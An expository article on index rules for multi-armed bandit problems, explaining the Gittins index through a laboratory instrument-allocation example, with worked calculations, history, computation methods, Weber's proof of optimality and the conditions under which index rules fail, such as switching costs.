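# Index rules for giving scarce trials to agents whose types are still being learned

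## Agents, types and trials: the decision to be made

An index rule is a way to decide who gets the next chance when chances are few and nobody yet knows how good the candidates are. The decision-maker computes one number for each candidate from that candidate's own record, then gives the next chance to the candidate with the highest number. The theory grew out of what statisticians call bandit problems, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with different, unknown odds. Clinical trial designers, economists and operations researchers study the same problem but use different terms, so what one field calls treatments and patients, another calls projects and resources.

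The head of a laboratory has one slot a month on an expensive instrument, and six researchers want it. Two have used the instrument for years, and the head knows what they can produce in a month. The other four are new. They have good references, but the head has learned not to depend on those, and the only reliable way to find out what a newcomer can do is to give them a slot. The newcomer will probably produce less that month than a veteran would have, but if they turn out to be excellent, the head can use that knowledge every month afterwards.

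The researchers are *agents*, or candidates for a trial (the bandit literature calls them "arms"). Each agent has a *type*, a fixed quality that the head cannot observe and that determines how the agent's trials tend to turn out. An *opportunity* is a moment when the head can run a trial, here the monthly slot. A *trial* uses one opportunity on one agent and yields a payoff, information about the agent's type, or both. The head's *belief* about an agent is a probability distribution over the agent's type, given the record so far, and the mean of that distribution is the agent's *expected type*.

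An *index* is a number computed only from one agent's own record and characteristics. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) describes a score called the knowledge gradient that ranks agents much as an index would, but does not call it an index because it depends on the other agent's record. The simplest index is the expected payoff of an agent's next trial. The *myopic rule* always chooses the agent for whom this index is highest.

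### How a record changes a belief

Suppose that each trial either succeeds or fails, and that an agent's type is its chance of success, θ. Before any trial, the head might regard every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which is the uniform prior. After each trial, the head uses Bayes' rule to revise this belief, multiplying the belief at each value of θ by the probability of what happened (θ for a success, 1 − θ for a failure) and rescaling so that the total is 1 again. After s successes and f failures, the belief is a Beta distribution with density proportional to θˢ(1 − θ)ᶠ. The expected type is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), so the uniform prior counts for as much as one success and one failure already on the record.

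A newcomer's expected type starts at 1/2, rises to 2/3 and then 3/4 after two successes, and falls to 3/5 after a failure. The density of the type is then 12θ²(1 − θ), which is still very wide. A colleague with 20 successes and 13 failures has an expected type of 21/35, also 0.6, so the myopic rule ranks the two equally. One more success would raise the newcomer to 0.67 but the colleague only to 0.61, and one more failure would lower them to 0.50 and 0.58. A trial of the newcomer can therefore change the head's mind far more than a trial of the colleague.

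On average, however, neither trial changes the estimate. The newcomer succeeds with probability 0.6, which raises the estimate to 2/3, and fails with probability 0.4, which lowers it to 1/2, so the expected estimate after the trial is 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.6, the same as before. The information is valuable only because the head can act differently after seeing the result.

A *revealing trial* shows the head an agent's type exactly. For example, a researcher may bring a new technique that either works on this instrument or does not. The agent is worth h per trial with probability p and otherwise nothing, so the expected type is ph. After one trial the head knows whether the agent is worth h or 0, and further trials add no information about the type. Real agents seldom reveal their types so completely, but this case can be worked out exactly by hand. It is also a standard model in economics.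 *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) uses boxes whose contents are revealed on opening, including one that contains 14 with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing.

### Using the best-looking agent or learning about another

Suppose that a veteran yields 5 in every slot. Such an agent, whose payoff per trial is already certain, is a *known agent* and provides a standard for judging the others. A single trial reveals a newcomer's type, which is 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0, so the expected type is 3. With one slot left, the head should use the veteran. With two left, trying the newcomer first yields an expected 3 in the first slot and 6.5 in the second, because the head keeps the newcomer with probability 0.3 and returns to the veteran's 5 with probability 0.7. The total of 9.5 is just short of the 10 from using the veteran twice. With three slots, trying the newcomer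 first is better, with an expected total of 16 against 15, and over a year of monthly slots the totals are 74.5 and 60.

The same trade-off holds for any numbers. Suppose the known agent yields k per slot, and the newcomer yields h with probability p and nothing otherwise. On average, trying the newcomer loses k − ph in the current slot and gains p(h − k) in each later one. A newcomer who is probably worse than the known agent can therefore still deserve the next slot if enough slots follow.

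The decision-maker must choose between exploitation, which means using the agent who looks best, and exploration, which means using another in order to learn. Weber's slides, *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, quote the statistician Peter Whittle, for whom bandit problems embody a conflict present in all human action, "information versus immediate payoff". An uncertain agent's *Gittins index* is the payoff per trial of a known agent that would make the decision-maker indifferent between the two, when payoffs lose a constant fraction of their value with each period of delay. In an example from the slides, where the loss is 10 percent per period, a drug with one success and two failures has an index of 0.5163, and a drug with five successes and six failures has an index of 0.5156. Their expected types are 0.40 and 0.46. (The slides print 3/7 and 7/15, which counts the uniform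 prior twice, but the order is the same.) The doctor should therefore try the first drug next, because so much less is known about it that its index is slightly higher despite its lower expected type.

Ignoring the conflict can make it much more likely that the best option is missed. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, simulated trials with four treatments. The myopic rule, which always uses the treatment with the best current estimate, failed to favour the best experimental treatment about 27 percent of the time, compared with about 0.5 percent for the Gittins index. Under the myopic rule, a good agent who is unlucky early on may get no further trials, and without them the agent's estimate never recovers.

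The myopic rule is sometimes optimal. Jacko recounts that Bradt, Johnson and Karlin proved this in 1956 for two agents whose chances of success add up to 1. A success by one agent is then exactly as informative as a failure by the other, so the decision-maker learns the same amount whoever gets the trial and can choose the agent with the higher expected payoff. Learning conflicts with immediate payoff only when learning about an agent requires using that agent.

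### Why the exact solution is out of reach

In principle the head could list every possible plan for the year, compute the expected return of each, and pick the best. Bellman (1954) considered this procedure reasonable and straightforward but often impractical, since the number of plans is enormous even for modest problems. His alternative, dynamic programming, works backwards. With one opportunity left, the best choice is the agent with the highest expected payoff. With two left, the head takes every combination of records that could exist at that point and adds, for each agent, the payoff expected now to the value of choosing well after each possible result. Each earlier stage builds on the one after it. In a problem without a final stage, the value F of a set of records satisfies

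F(x₁, …, xₙ) = maxᵢ { rᵢ(xᵢ) + β · E[F(x₁, …, xᵢ′, …, xₙ)] }

where xᵢ is the record of agent i, rᵢ(xᵢ) is the payoff expected from that agent's next trial, xᵢ′ is the record after the trial, and E is the average over its possible results. The *discount factor* β is the number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a payoff for each period of delay.

F is hard to compute because it depends on all the records together. If one agent's record can take m forms, the records of n agents can take mⁿ. Niño-Mora (2023), in *Markovian restless bandits and index policies*, identifies this exponential growth as the obstacle to the conventional solution. When each trial either succeeds or fails and the calculation is cut off after T trials, Villar and colleagues count (T − 1)!/((2K)!(T − 2K − 1)!) separate evaluations for K agents. With T = 100, that is 3.8 million for two agents and 1.1 billion for three. The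 same formula gives about 171 billion for the laboratory's four newcomers.

Adding trials increases the computation much less than adding agents does. In 1964 a programmer on a Univac 1105 solved the case of two agents with a cut-off at 25 trials. Jacko finds the exactly optimal first choice for two agents and 4,440 trials on one machine with 31 gigabytes of memory, and lists the belief that such calculations are impossible among the myths of the field. But with more agents, the computation quickly becomes too large even for faster computers. An index avoids this growth because the decision-maker handles each agent separately. For T = 100, the calculation that Villar and colleagues describe takes 4,851 steps for each value of the known agent tested against the uncertain one, regardless of the number of agents.

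### Four questions about what is scarce

Splitting the problem up this way can lose a good deal, though in some situations it loses nothing. The right rule depends on what is scarce, and the answers to four questions largely determine the choice.

*Do payoffs during the trials count, or only a final choice?* In the laboratory, every month's results matter. Robbins's *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (1952) describes the same structure with two coins of unknown bias, a fixed number of tosses and a dollar for each head. There is "no terminal decision", and the whole problem is which coin to toss. If the head of the laboratory were instead using the slots as auditions for one permanent post, and would discard the research they produced, only the final choice would count. A failed audition would use up a slot but do no other harm, and an audition that could not change the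 appointment would be worthless, even if the best researcher in the building performed it. Scully and Terenin's box problem is also of this kind, because the player may open many boxes but keeps the contents of only one.

Each trial may have a cost, the number of trials may be capped, or neither may apply. With a cost per trial, the decision-maker can continue for as long as trials are worth their price. Robbins considers a charge of c per toss, so that the player stops once it seems nearly certain that neither coin has a probability of heads above c. He remarks that this amounts to adding a third population to the two coins. In the terms used here, stopping is an agent whose type is already known. With a *cap*, a fixed maximum number of trials, giving a slot to one researcher leaves one fewer for everybody else, and the value of a slot depends on how many remain. Sometimes the decision-maker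 can replace the cap with a charge per trial equal to the value of one more opportunity, its *shadow price*, though this is usually an approximation. With neither a cost nor a cap, slots recur every month without end, and the only pressure is that later payoffs count for less.

*How many agents can the decision-maker try at once?* With three instruments, the head fills three slots on the same day, so the result from one slot cannot guide the choice for the other two. The natural extension of the rule is to choose the agents with the three highest indices, but this is not necessarily the best choice.

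*Do agents change while they wait?* So far, a researcher who gets no slot has kept the same type and record. A real researcher may get rusty, or improve by using somebody else's instrument. The head's belief should then change even without a trial, and the type can no longer be assumed fixed. Agents that can change while they wait are called restless. This question is connected to the cap on trials. Jacko points out that a fixed number of trials makes every agent restless in a formal sense, because the number of trials left is part of each agent's state and falls whether or not that agent is in use.

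### Early history

Thompson, a biostatistician at Yale, posed the problem in 1933 for two medical treatments, and used Bayes' rule to reduce the number of patients who could expect the worse one. Robbins, apparently unaware of this work, posed it again in 1952 without any prior belief. He showed that a player who keeps a coin after heads and switches after tails loses at most about 17 cents a toss in the long run compared with always tossing the better coin, while a player who picks one blindly and sticks to it can lose as much as 50 cents. He also showed that a rule with compulsory tosses of each coin at ever longer intervals reduces the long-run loss per toss to zero. Whittle later said that the problem had so worn out wartime analysts that somebody proposed dropping it over Germany as intellectual sabotage. In 1956 Bradt, Johnson and Karlin restored the prior belief and introduced the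 name "two-armed bandit". For one known and one uncertain agent, they found a critical number for choosing between them, which depends on the belief about the uncertain agent and the number of trials left. In the same year Bellman replaced the fixed number of trials with an endless discounted series, and the critical number then depended only on the belief. Niño-Mora recognises an index in both results, though each dealt with a single uncertain agent. Gittins and Jones extended the approach to any number of uncertain agents in a paper they read in Budapest in 1972 and published in 1974. They showed that if agents are tried one at a time and don't change while they wait, the decision-maker can compute such a number for each agent separately, choose the highest every time, and do as well as the full calculation would allow.

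## Turning an agent's record into an index

The comparison with a known agent that defines the Gittins index also gives a way to compute it, one agent at a time.

### A known agent as the yardstick

Suppose that in each slot the head of the laboratory must choose between a newcomer and a known agent who always yields λ. Slots recur without end, and the discount factor is β. Once the known agent is the best choice, it remains so in every later slot, because the newcomer's record does not change while the known agent is used. Switching to the known agent is therefore permanent. The literature calls this retirement, and it is worth λ + βλ + β²λ + … = λ/(1 − β). The head should try the newcomer if λ is very low and retire at once if it is very high. The newcomer's Gittins index is the λ at which these two options are equally good.

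For a newcomer with a revealing trial, worth h per trial with probability p and otherwise nothing, the calculation takes one line. If the first trial goes well, the head keeps the newcomer and collects h/(1 − β) in total. If it goes badly, the head has earned nothing and retires one slot later, which is worth βλ/(1 − β). The head is indifferent when

λ/(1 − β) = p · h/(1 − β) + (1 − p) · βλ/(1 − β)

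and solving for λ gives

index = ph / (1 − β(1 − p)).

With p = 0.3, h = 1 and β = 0.95, the index is 0.3/0.335 = 0.896. The newcomer therefore ranks above a known agent worth 0.85, even though the newcomer's expected type is only 0.3. Using the known agent forever gives a discounted total of 0.85 × 20 = 17, while trying the newcomer first gives an expected discounted total of 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 0.95 × 17 = 17.3. If the known agent is worth 0.9, the totals are 18 and 17.97, so the head should keep using the known agent.

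The index depends heavily on the discount factor β. The same newcomer has an index of 0.46 at β = 0.5 and 0.98 at β = 0.99. As β approaches 1, the index approaches h, however small p is, because the loss from one wasted slot is tiny compared with the value of an endless run of good ones. At β = 0 only the next trial matters, so the index is the expected type.

### The best average payoff before stopping

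The second definition does without the known agent. A *stopping rule* is a plan that settles, after each trial of an agent, whether to stop or go on, using only the results so far. "Stop after the first failure" is a stopping rule. "Stop just before the first failure" is not, because nobody could follow it without foresight. For a rule that allows at least one trial and stops after τ trials (τ may depend on the results, and may be infinite), define

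N = E[r₀ + βr₁ + … + β^(τ−1) r_(τ−1)]

D = E[1 + β + … + β^(τ−1)]

where r₀ is the payoff expected from the first trial, r₁ the payoff expected from the second given the result of the first, and so on. N is the expected discounted payoff and D is the expected discounted number of trials, so N/D is the average payoff per trial while the agent is in use. The Gittins index is the highest N/D that any stopping rule can achieve.

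To see that the two definitions agree, suppose that the head follows some stopping rule with the newcomer and then retires to the known agent. Compared with retiring at once, the head gains N but gives up λ in every slot that the newcomer uses, so the net gain is N − λD, which is positive exactly when N/D is above λ. Some rule therefore makes the newcomer worth trying whenever λ is below the highest N/D, and no rule does when λ is above it, so the head is indifferent when λ equals the highest N/D. In *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit*, Makowski, Piotrowski and Cieśliński (2026) describe this threshold as the highest price per trial that is still worth paying to keep using the agent.

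For the newcomer with p = 0.3, stopping after one trial whatever happens gives N/D = 0.3, and never stopping gives 6/20 = 0.3. If the head stops after a bad first trial and otherwise never stops, N is still 6, because a bad agent would have added nothing, but D falls from 20 to 6.7 and the ratio rises to 0.896. The index exceeds the expected type only because the head can drop a bad agent and keep a good one.

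### Records of successes and failures

When each trial succeeds or fails, one result no longer reveals an agent's type, and the index has no such simple formula. Villar and colleagues tabulate it for β = 0.99, ignoring everything after 750 trials, by which time a payoff has lost more than 99.9 percent of its value. An agent with no record and a uniform prior on its success rate has an index of 0.8699, so the head should prefer it to a veteran whose success rate is known to be 85 percent. One success raises the index to 0.9102, and one failure lowers it to 0.7005.

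*Computing Optimal Sequential Allocation Rules In Clinical Trials* (Katehakis and Derman, 1985) had already given tables for lower discount factors. Its entries are totals over the whole series of trials, so multiplying them by 1 − β gives the index per trial. The figures below come from both sets of tables and all use a uniform prior.

| Record | Expected type | β = 0.5 | β = 0.75 | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 |
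|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trials | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| 1 success | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 1 failure | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 2 successes, 1 failure | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 1 success, 2 failures | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| 4 successes, 4 failures | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

The discount factor can reverse the ranking of two agents. At β = 0.9, an agent with two successes and one failure ranks just above one with no record (0.707 against 0.703). At β = 0.99, the agent with no record is clearly ahead (0.870 against 0.827), because there is more time to benefit from what a trial might reveal.

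Villar and colleagues single out a pair of treatments much like the two drugs in Weber's slides. The first has had one success and two failures, and the second has had five of each. The first has a lower expected type (0.4 versus 0.5) but a higher index at β = 0.99 (0.6726 versus 0.6504).

An agent's *learning component* is its index minus the expected payoff of its next trial. It is never negative, since stopping after a single trial already achieves the expected payoff. It is 0.273 for the less-tried treatment and 0.150 for the other. The less-tried treatment's expected payoff is 0.1 lower, but its learning component is 0.122 higher, so its index is slightly higher. The learning component shrinks as evidence accumulates. At β = 0.99 it is 0.370 for an agent with no record, 0.284 after one success and one failure, and 0.170 after four of each. In Katehakis and Derman's table for β = 0.9,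 it is only 0.004 for an agent with 99 successes and 99 failures.

The learning component can differ between agents whose types are equally uncertain, as measured by the variance of the belief. After a single trial the variance is 1/18 whether the trial succeeded or failed, but at β = 0.99 the learning component is 0.244 after a success and 0.367 after a failure, because an agent with a low estimate has more room to turn out better than estimated.

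Looking one trial ahead is not enough either. The knowledge gradient, the score that Jacko contrasts with an index, values a trial as if it were the last chance to learn. *On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy* (Edwards, Fearnhead and Glazebrook, 2016) shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that one agent has failed once and another has failed twice, so that their expected types are 1/3 and 1/4. Another failure by the first agent would only bring the two level, so no single result for that agent can change which looks best. The knowledge gradient therefore sets the value of learning about the first agent at zero. A success by the second agent would raise its expected type to 2/5, putting it ahead. At β = 0.9 the scores are 0.33 and 0.40, so the rule picks the second agent, which has the worse estimate and the longer record. The Gittins indices are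 0.50 and 0.38, which favor the first.

### When the expected type gives the same order

Ranking agents by expected type and ranking them by index give different orders exactly when some agent has a lower expected payoff than another but a learning component that is larger by more than the difference in expected payoffs. The decision-maker needs the indices to apply this test, but in several common cases it is clear without them whether the rankings agree.

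Edwards and colleagues report a theorem by Yu that relates the index to an agent's expected type and to n, the number of trials on the agent's record plus the weight of the prior (2 for a uniform prior). It covers a broad family of payoff distributions, including successes and failures. The index rises with the expected type if n is fixed, and falls as n grows if the expected type is fixed. Agents with the same n therefore rank in the same order by index as by expected type. The two rankings can disagree only when the agent with the lower expected type has the smaller n. Even when all agents start with the same n, the agreement may last for only one trial, because the agent who gets it then has a longer record than the rest.

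A similar result holds when payoffs vary continuously. Suppose that each result is the agent's type plus normally distributed noise, and that the belief about the type is also normal. *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process* (Yao, 2006) shows that the index is then the mean of the belief plus a learning component that does not depend on the mean. This component never falls as the variance of the belief rises, and never rises as the noise increases. Precise results can't be worth less than noisy ones, because a decision-maker could always blur them at random and follow any plan designed for noisy results. The expected type is enough to rank agents when the beliefs about them have equal variance and their results are equally noisy, but not when one agent's output is harder to judge than another's.

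In both of these cases, a trial can make the index and the expected type rank agents differently. *A Class of Bandit Problems Yielding Myopic Optimal Strategies* (Banks and Sundaram, 1992) identifies problems in which the two rankings always agree. Every agent is one of the same two kinds, each with its own distribution of payoffs, and the decision-maker doesn't know which agents are of the better kind. The index and the expected type both strictly increase with the probability that an agent is of the better kind, so the myopic rule is optimal for the whole series of trials, whatever the discount factor and the shape of the two distributions.

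Newcomers with revealing trials belong to this class if they all share the same h, since their index, ph/(1 − β(1 − p)), then increases with p, but not if h differs. For example, at β = 0.95, a newcomer worth 3 with probability 0.1 has an index of 2.07, while one worth 1 with probability 0.3 has an index of 0.896, although both have an expected type of 0.3. A known agent worth 0.85 also falls outside the class because it is neither of the two kinds. The myopic rule therefore chooses correctly among identical-looking newcomers but fails when one of the candidates is a veteran.

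The disagreement is greatest when the decision-maker is very patient. Chakravorty and Mahajan (2014), in *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation*, cite a result by Kelly that, as β approaches 1, the index rule chooses the agent with the fewest failures and breaks ties in favour of the most successes. In the limit, no fixed number of successes makes up for one extra failure. At β = 0.99, enough successes still can. In Villar and colleagues' table, an agent with no record (0.870) ranks above one with three successes and one failure (0.853) but below one with four successes and one failure (0.872).

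### Computing the index

The most direct method, *calibration*, follows the first definition. Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, sets it out in full. The decision-maker picks a trial value of λ and asks whether the uncertain agent is worth using against a known agent who pays λ. Let V be how much better the best plan is than retiring at once. For a record with expected type μ,

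V = max{ 0, μ − λ + β[μ · V(after a success) + (1 − μ) · V(after a failure)] }.

The calculation starts from records many trials ahead and treats learning as finished there, so V is the larger of 0 and (μ − λ)/(1 − β). It then works back to the present record. If V there is positive, the index is above λ; otherwise it is at or below λ. Each result halves the range in which the index can lie.

Edwards starts from two bounds that are quick to compute. The lower bound comes from looking only one trial ahead, and the upper bound from assuming that one trial reveals the type completely. For an agent with a uniform prior at β = 0.99, the bounds are 0.663 and 0.909, and halving the interval between them twelve times locates the index to within 0.0001.

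The calculation must look further ahead when β is higher. For the uniform prior, Edwards finds that looking 60 trials ahead gives an error of 0.0001 at β = 0.9. At β = 0.99, the error is 0.018 with 100 trials and 0.0007 with 400. These errors are much smaller than the payoffs that the calculation leaves out, because the type of an agent still in use after hundreds of trials is almost known. On one desktop processor, Edwards computed 5,151 indices to four decimal places in just over four minutes. The same table works for agents who arrive later, and after each trial the decision-maker looks up a new index only for the agent just tried. Small errors do little harm because they change the choice only between agents whose indices are nearly equal, where either choice is nearly as good.

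Katehakis and Veinott avoid searching over λ by replacing the known agent with an option to restart, which returns the agent to its present record at any time. This works because, at the point of indifference, retiring is worth exactly as much as starting with that record. If W is the value of the best plan with this option, the index is (1 − β)W. For the revealing-trial newcomer, W = ph/(1 − β) + (1 − p)βW, which again gives an index of ph/(1 − β(1 − p)). If the head had an endless supply of identical newcomers and replaced each failure with another until a good one turned up, the discounted average payoff per slot would be 0.896. Katehakis and Derman used the restart method for their tables. They cut the calculation off twice, once assuming that all later trials succeed and once assuming that the agent's estimate never changes again, and looked far enough ahead to bring the two answers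 close together.

If an agent can be in only a few states, you can calculate the index exactly by hand from the second definition. Chakravorty and Mahajan's example has four states, with rewards of 16, 19, 30 and 4 per trial, and β = 0.75. The state with reward 30 has an index of 30, because further trials can only lower the average. The state with reward 16 leads to the one with reward 30 with probability 0.8. The best plan is to continue only if that happens, which gives an index of (16 + 0.75 × 0.8 × 30)/(1 + 0.75 × 0.8) = 21.25. The state with reward 19 has an index of 20.37, so it ranks below the one with reward 16.

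Normal beliefs are harder because a result can take any value. For a belief with variance v and noise with standard deviation σ, the learning component is σ times its value for unit noise and variance v/σ², so one list of unit-noise values is enough for each β. Edwards computes each value to three decimal places in about 12 seconds. Brezzi and Lai proposed a closed-form approximation that treats the trials as a continuous stream. With unit noise and c = −ln β, their learning component is √v · Ψ(v/c), where Ψ is a function in five pieces. When v/c is at most 0.2, this reduces to v/√(2c). The continuous version lets the decision-maker stop at any instant, not only between trials, which makes the index slightly too high. Yao therefore subtracts 0.583v/√(1 + v). At β = 0.9 and v = 0.02, roughly the variance after 50 trials, the correction lowers the learning component from 0.044 to 0.032.

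Chakravorty and Mahajan also give a version of Brezzi and Lai's formula for successes and failures, and call it good when β is above 0.8 and both counts, including the prior, are above 4. The exact tables suggest more caution. For an agent with four successes and four failures, the formula gives 0.556 at β = 0.9, close to the exact 0.568, but at β = 0.99 it gives 0.587 against 0.670. That error is about half the learning component and large enough to put agents in the wrong order. There is little reason to accept it when an exact table takes minutes to compute. The approximations are more useful where a table is impractical. Scully and Terenin still regard computing the index as a significant open problem when an agent's state varies continuously, especially when the state takes many numbers to describe.

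## Why giving each trial to the highest index is optimal, and what that requires

An agent's index comes from a comparison with a known agent, so it is not obvious that the head of the laboratory should use it to choose among several uncertain agents. She can leave one newcomer, try another and come back, so the best order might depend on everybody in the running. Weber's slides retell a story of Whittle's in which one eminent researcher asks another how he would react to news that somebody had solved the bandit problem, and the other replies that it "is not of such a nature that it can be solved". Gittins and Jones solved it under particular conditions.

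### The theorem

The decision-maker wants the highest expected discounted total of payoffs, and the following conditions hold:

- Slots recur without end, and exactly one agent gets a trial in each.
- A trial yields a payoff and changes the agent's record. Both depend only on that agent's record so far, and payoffs stay within fixed limits.
- Agents who are waiting yield nothing and do not change.
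- The agents' types are independent, so one agent's results say nothing about another's type.
- A payoff t slots from now counts βᵗ times as much as a payoff now, with the same β below 1 for every agent.
- Moving from one agent to another costs nothing.
- The same agents are available throughout.

Banks and Sundaram (1994), in *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index*, state that a policy is optimal if and only if it always gives the trial to an agent with the highest Gittins index, except in situations that have zero probability of arising. Ties can be broken in any way.

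The theorem still holds when agents differ in their prior records, in the size of their payoffs and in how quickly they reveal their types. It also holds when agents improve or tire through use, as long as each agent's changes depend only on its own trials. But "optimal" means best according to the head's beliefs, so the rule can perform badly if the prior is badly chosen.

### A proof by charges

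Weber (1992), in *On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits*, proved the theorem by imagining that the decision-maker pays for each trial. When there is a single agent, whom the decision-maker can stop using at any time, the *fair charge* is the highest constant price per trial at which the decision-maker would still agree to at least one trial. This price is the Gittins index, and the best plan just breaks even when trials are charged at it.

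For the newcomer with p = 0.3, h = 1 and β = 0.95, the fair charge is 0.896. The first trial brings in 0.3 on average, so the head expects to lose 0.596 on it. If the newcomer is good, the head then gains 0.1045 in every later slot. Before the first trial, the expected discounted value of these gains is 0.3 × 19 × 0.1045 = 0.596, which equals the expected loss.

If the newcomer turns out to be bad, the head would stop rather than keep paying 0.896. Weber then lowers the charge to the agent's new index, here 0, which makes continuing just worthwhile again. The charge never goes back up, so if the newcomer proves good and the index rises to 1, the head still pays only 0.896. This *prevailing charge* is the lowest index the agent has had so far.

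Now suppose there are several agents, each with a prevailing charge. No policy can give the head a positive expected profit. Between two reductions an agent's charge is constant, and Weber has set it so that the best stopping rule only breaks even. Pausing an agent and returning later doesn't help, because a pause of one slot multiplies everything the agent brings in afterwards by β. On average, that is the same as continuing at once with probability β and stopping for good with probability 1 − β. Pausing is therefore equivalent to a mixture of stopping rules, none of which makes a profit.

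The index rule breaks even because it never abandons an agent whose current index is above the prevailing charge. If the head abandoned such an agent, such as a newcomer who has just proved good, it would lose money because it would miss the gains that were meant to repay the early losses. Under the index rule, the agent in use had the highest index at the start, and the other agents' indices have not changed since. The head therefore has no reason to switch until the agent's index falls below that starting level, when the charge falls too.

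The index rule also collects the largest discounted total of charges. Each agent's charges form a sequence that never rises and depends only on that agent's own trials. By always choosing the highest charge, the head merges these sequences into a single one that never rises, and discounting makes it best to have the largest amounts first. Putting the steps together gives

payoffs of any policy ≤ charges under that policy ≤ charges under the index rule = payoffs of the index rule.

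The same method would fail with the payoffs themselves, because a high payoff may come after a low one. Weber's slides begin with two agents whose payoffs run 3, 10, 4, 9, 12, 1 and 5, 6, 2, 15, 2, 7. Suppose the head knows these numbers, nothing follows them, and β = 0.9. Always taking the larger of the next two payoffs gives a discounted total of 45.4. The charges are 7.25 for five trials and then 1 for the first agent, and 6.67 for four trials and then 4.37 for two for the second. To collect the charges in descending order, the head starts with the first agent, even though its next payoff is only 3, and stays for five trials to reach the 12. The discounted total is then 46.8, whether one adds up the payoffs or the charges.

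Weber also used this insight to show that an additional agent adds less value when more agents are already available. If the head has a veteran worth 0.85 and β = 0.95, one newcomer with p = 0.3 and h = 1 adds 0.305 to the discounted total. A second, identical newcomer adds 0.203, because the head needs the second only if the first fails.

There are many other proofs. Whittle's 1980 proof adds an option to retire, builds the value of the whole problem from the values of the one-agent problems, and checks that the result satisfies the dynamic programming equation. Scully and Terenin base their proof on it. The interchange argument starts with a plan that uses a lower-index agent too early and shows that swapping the order of the trials raises the total. Frostig and Weiss (2016), in *Four proofs of Gittins’ multiarmed bandit theorem*, attribute this argument to Gittins.

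### Where the proof depends on each condition

If two agents can have trials in the same slot, the head can no longer merge the charges freely, because one agent's first and second trials cannot take place at once. A high charge that comes second in an agent's sequence has to wait for the next slot, even if the other place in this slot goes to an agent with a low charge. Neither empty slots nor a price for each trial causes difficulty. An empty slot is equivalent to a known agent who yields nothing. When each trial has a price, the head should use the agent with the highest index if that index exceeds the price, and otherwise leave the slot empty (Niño-Mora, 2010, *Multi-armed restless bandits, index policies, and dynamic priority allocation*).

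The proof relies in two places on the assumption that agents do not change while they wait. If a waiting agent's index could rise, the head might have to leave the current agent before that agent's charge fell, and would no longer break even. If waiting could change an agent's later charges, their total would depend on more than the order in which the head collected them.

For a similar reason, the Gittins rule can fail when new agents appear in an arbitrary pattern, as Scully and Terenin point out. Suppose the head has the veteran worth 0.85 and the newcomer with an index of 0.896, and knows that an agent who yields 2 in every slot will arrive next month. Anything the head learns about the newcomer is now useless, so the veteran should get this month's slot. The index rule would give it to the newcomer and lose 0.55 on average. If new agents arrive at random, an index rule can still be optimal,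 and Niño-Mora lists this among the known extensions of the theorem.

Under constant discounting, a pause shrinks all of an agent's later payoffs in the same proportion, so the agent's index stays the same. Suppose instead that the head counts every payoff after this month at half its usual weight. The best plan is then to use the veteran worth 0.85 this month and try the newcomer next month, for a total of 9.07, compared with 8.80 for trying the newcomer at once. This plan puts the veteran first this month and the newcomer first next month, although neither record has changed, so no index based on the record alone can be right in both months. Banks and Sundaram cite a proof by Berry and Fristedt that the theorem requires constant discounting. The theorem fails in the same way when the number of slots is fixed, because the weight of payoffs drops suddenly to zero after the last slot. *A more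 general Pandora's rule?* (2015) credits Gittins and his co-authors with showing that the endless horizon, constant discounting and the use of one agent at a time are all necessary.

Finally, a trial has to provide payoff and information together, so that the head can do only one thing with each agent. If the head could also interview a newcomer without giving up a slot, each newcomer would have several possible sequences of charges. Scully and Terenin explain that the proof then fails because the best way to treat one agent may depend on how the others turn out, which the head does not yet know.

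### Switching costs

Switching between agents usually takes time or money. A new user of the instrument may need different settings and a day of training, and a firm that replaces a worker pays to recruit another. Banks and Sundaram found it hard to imagine a relevant economic decision without such switching costs, and asked whether another index could account for them.

An index computed from one agent alone cannot be enough if the cost of a switch depends on both the agent who leaves and the agent who arrives. Banks and Sundaram therefore studied a more favourable case, in which each agent has a fixed cost of arrival and a fixed cost of departure, and the index may depend on whether the agent is already in use. They needed to model only arrival costs, because charging d on departure is equivalent to charging d on arrival and refunding (1 − β)d for every slot of use. They proved that no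 index gives the optimal choice in every problem, even if every switch costs the same amount.

Any index places all agents in a single order. If agent Y ranks above a known agent that ranks level with agent X, then Y must rank above X. With switching costs, the best choices may not fit into any such order. Banks and Sundaram's example sets both β and the cost of a switch at 1/2. X and Y are newcomers whose trials reveal their types, and each is worth 1 per slot if good and 0 otherwise. X is good with probability 3/17 and Y with probability 27/50. The totals below follow from this set-up and assume that the head chooses well after the first decision.

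| In use now | Alternative | Total if the head stays | Total if the head switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Known agent worth 0.55 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Known agent worth 0.30 | Known agent worth 0.55 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Known agent worth 0.30 | Y | 0.600 | 0.603 |
| X | Y | 0.592 | 0.580 |

When the head is using X, staying with X is exactly as good as switching to the known agent worth 0.55. The same is true of staying with the known agent worth 0.30 when that agent is in use, so the two need the same index when in use. Switching to Y is better than staying with the agent worth 0.30, so Y needs a higher index than that agent, and therefore a higher index than X. But when X is in use, the head should stay with X rather than switch to Y.

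If Y fails, going back to the known agent worth 0.30 brings in 0.6 for a fee of 0.5, so that agent is still useful as a fallback. Going back to X brings in only 0.353 for the same fee, so the head would not do it. The value of trying Y therefore depends on which agent the head is leaving, and no number computed from Y alone can reflect that.

*Multi-token Markov Game with Switching Costs* (2021) extends the impossibility result to a search problem in which a player advances one of several systems at a time until one reaches its target.

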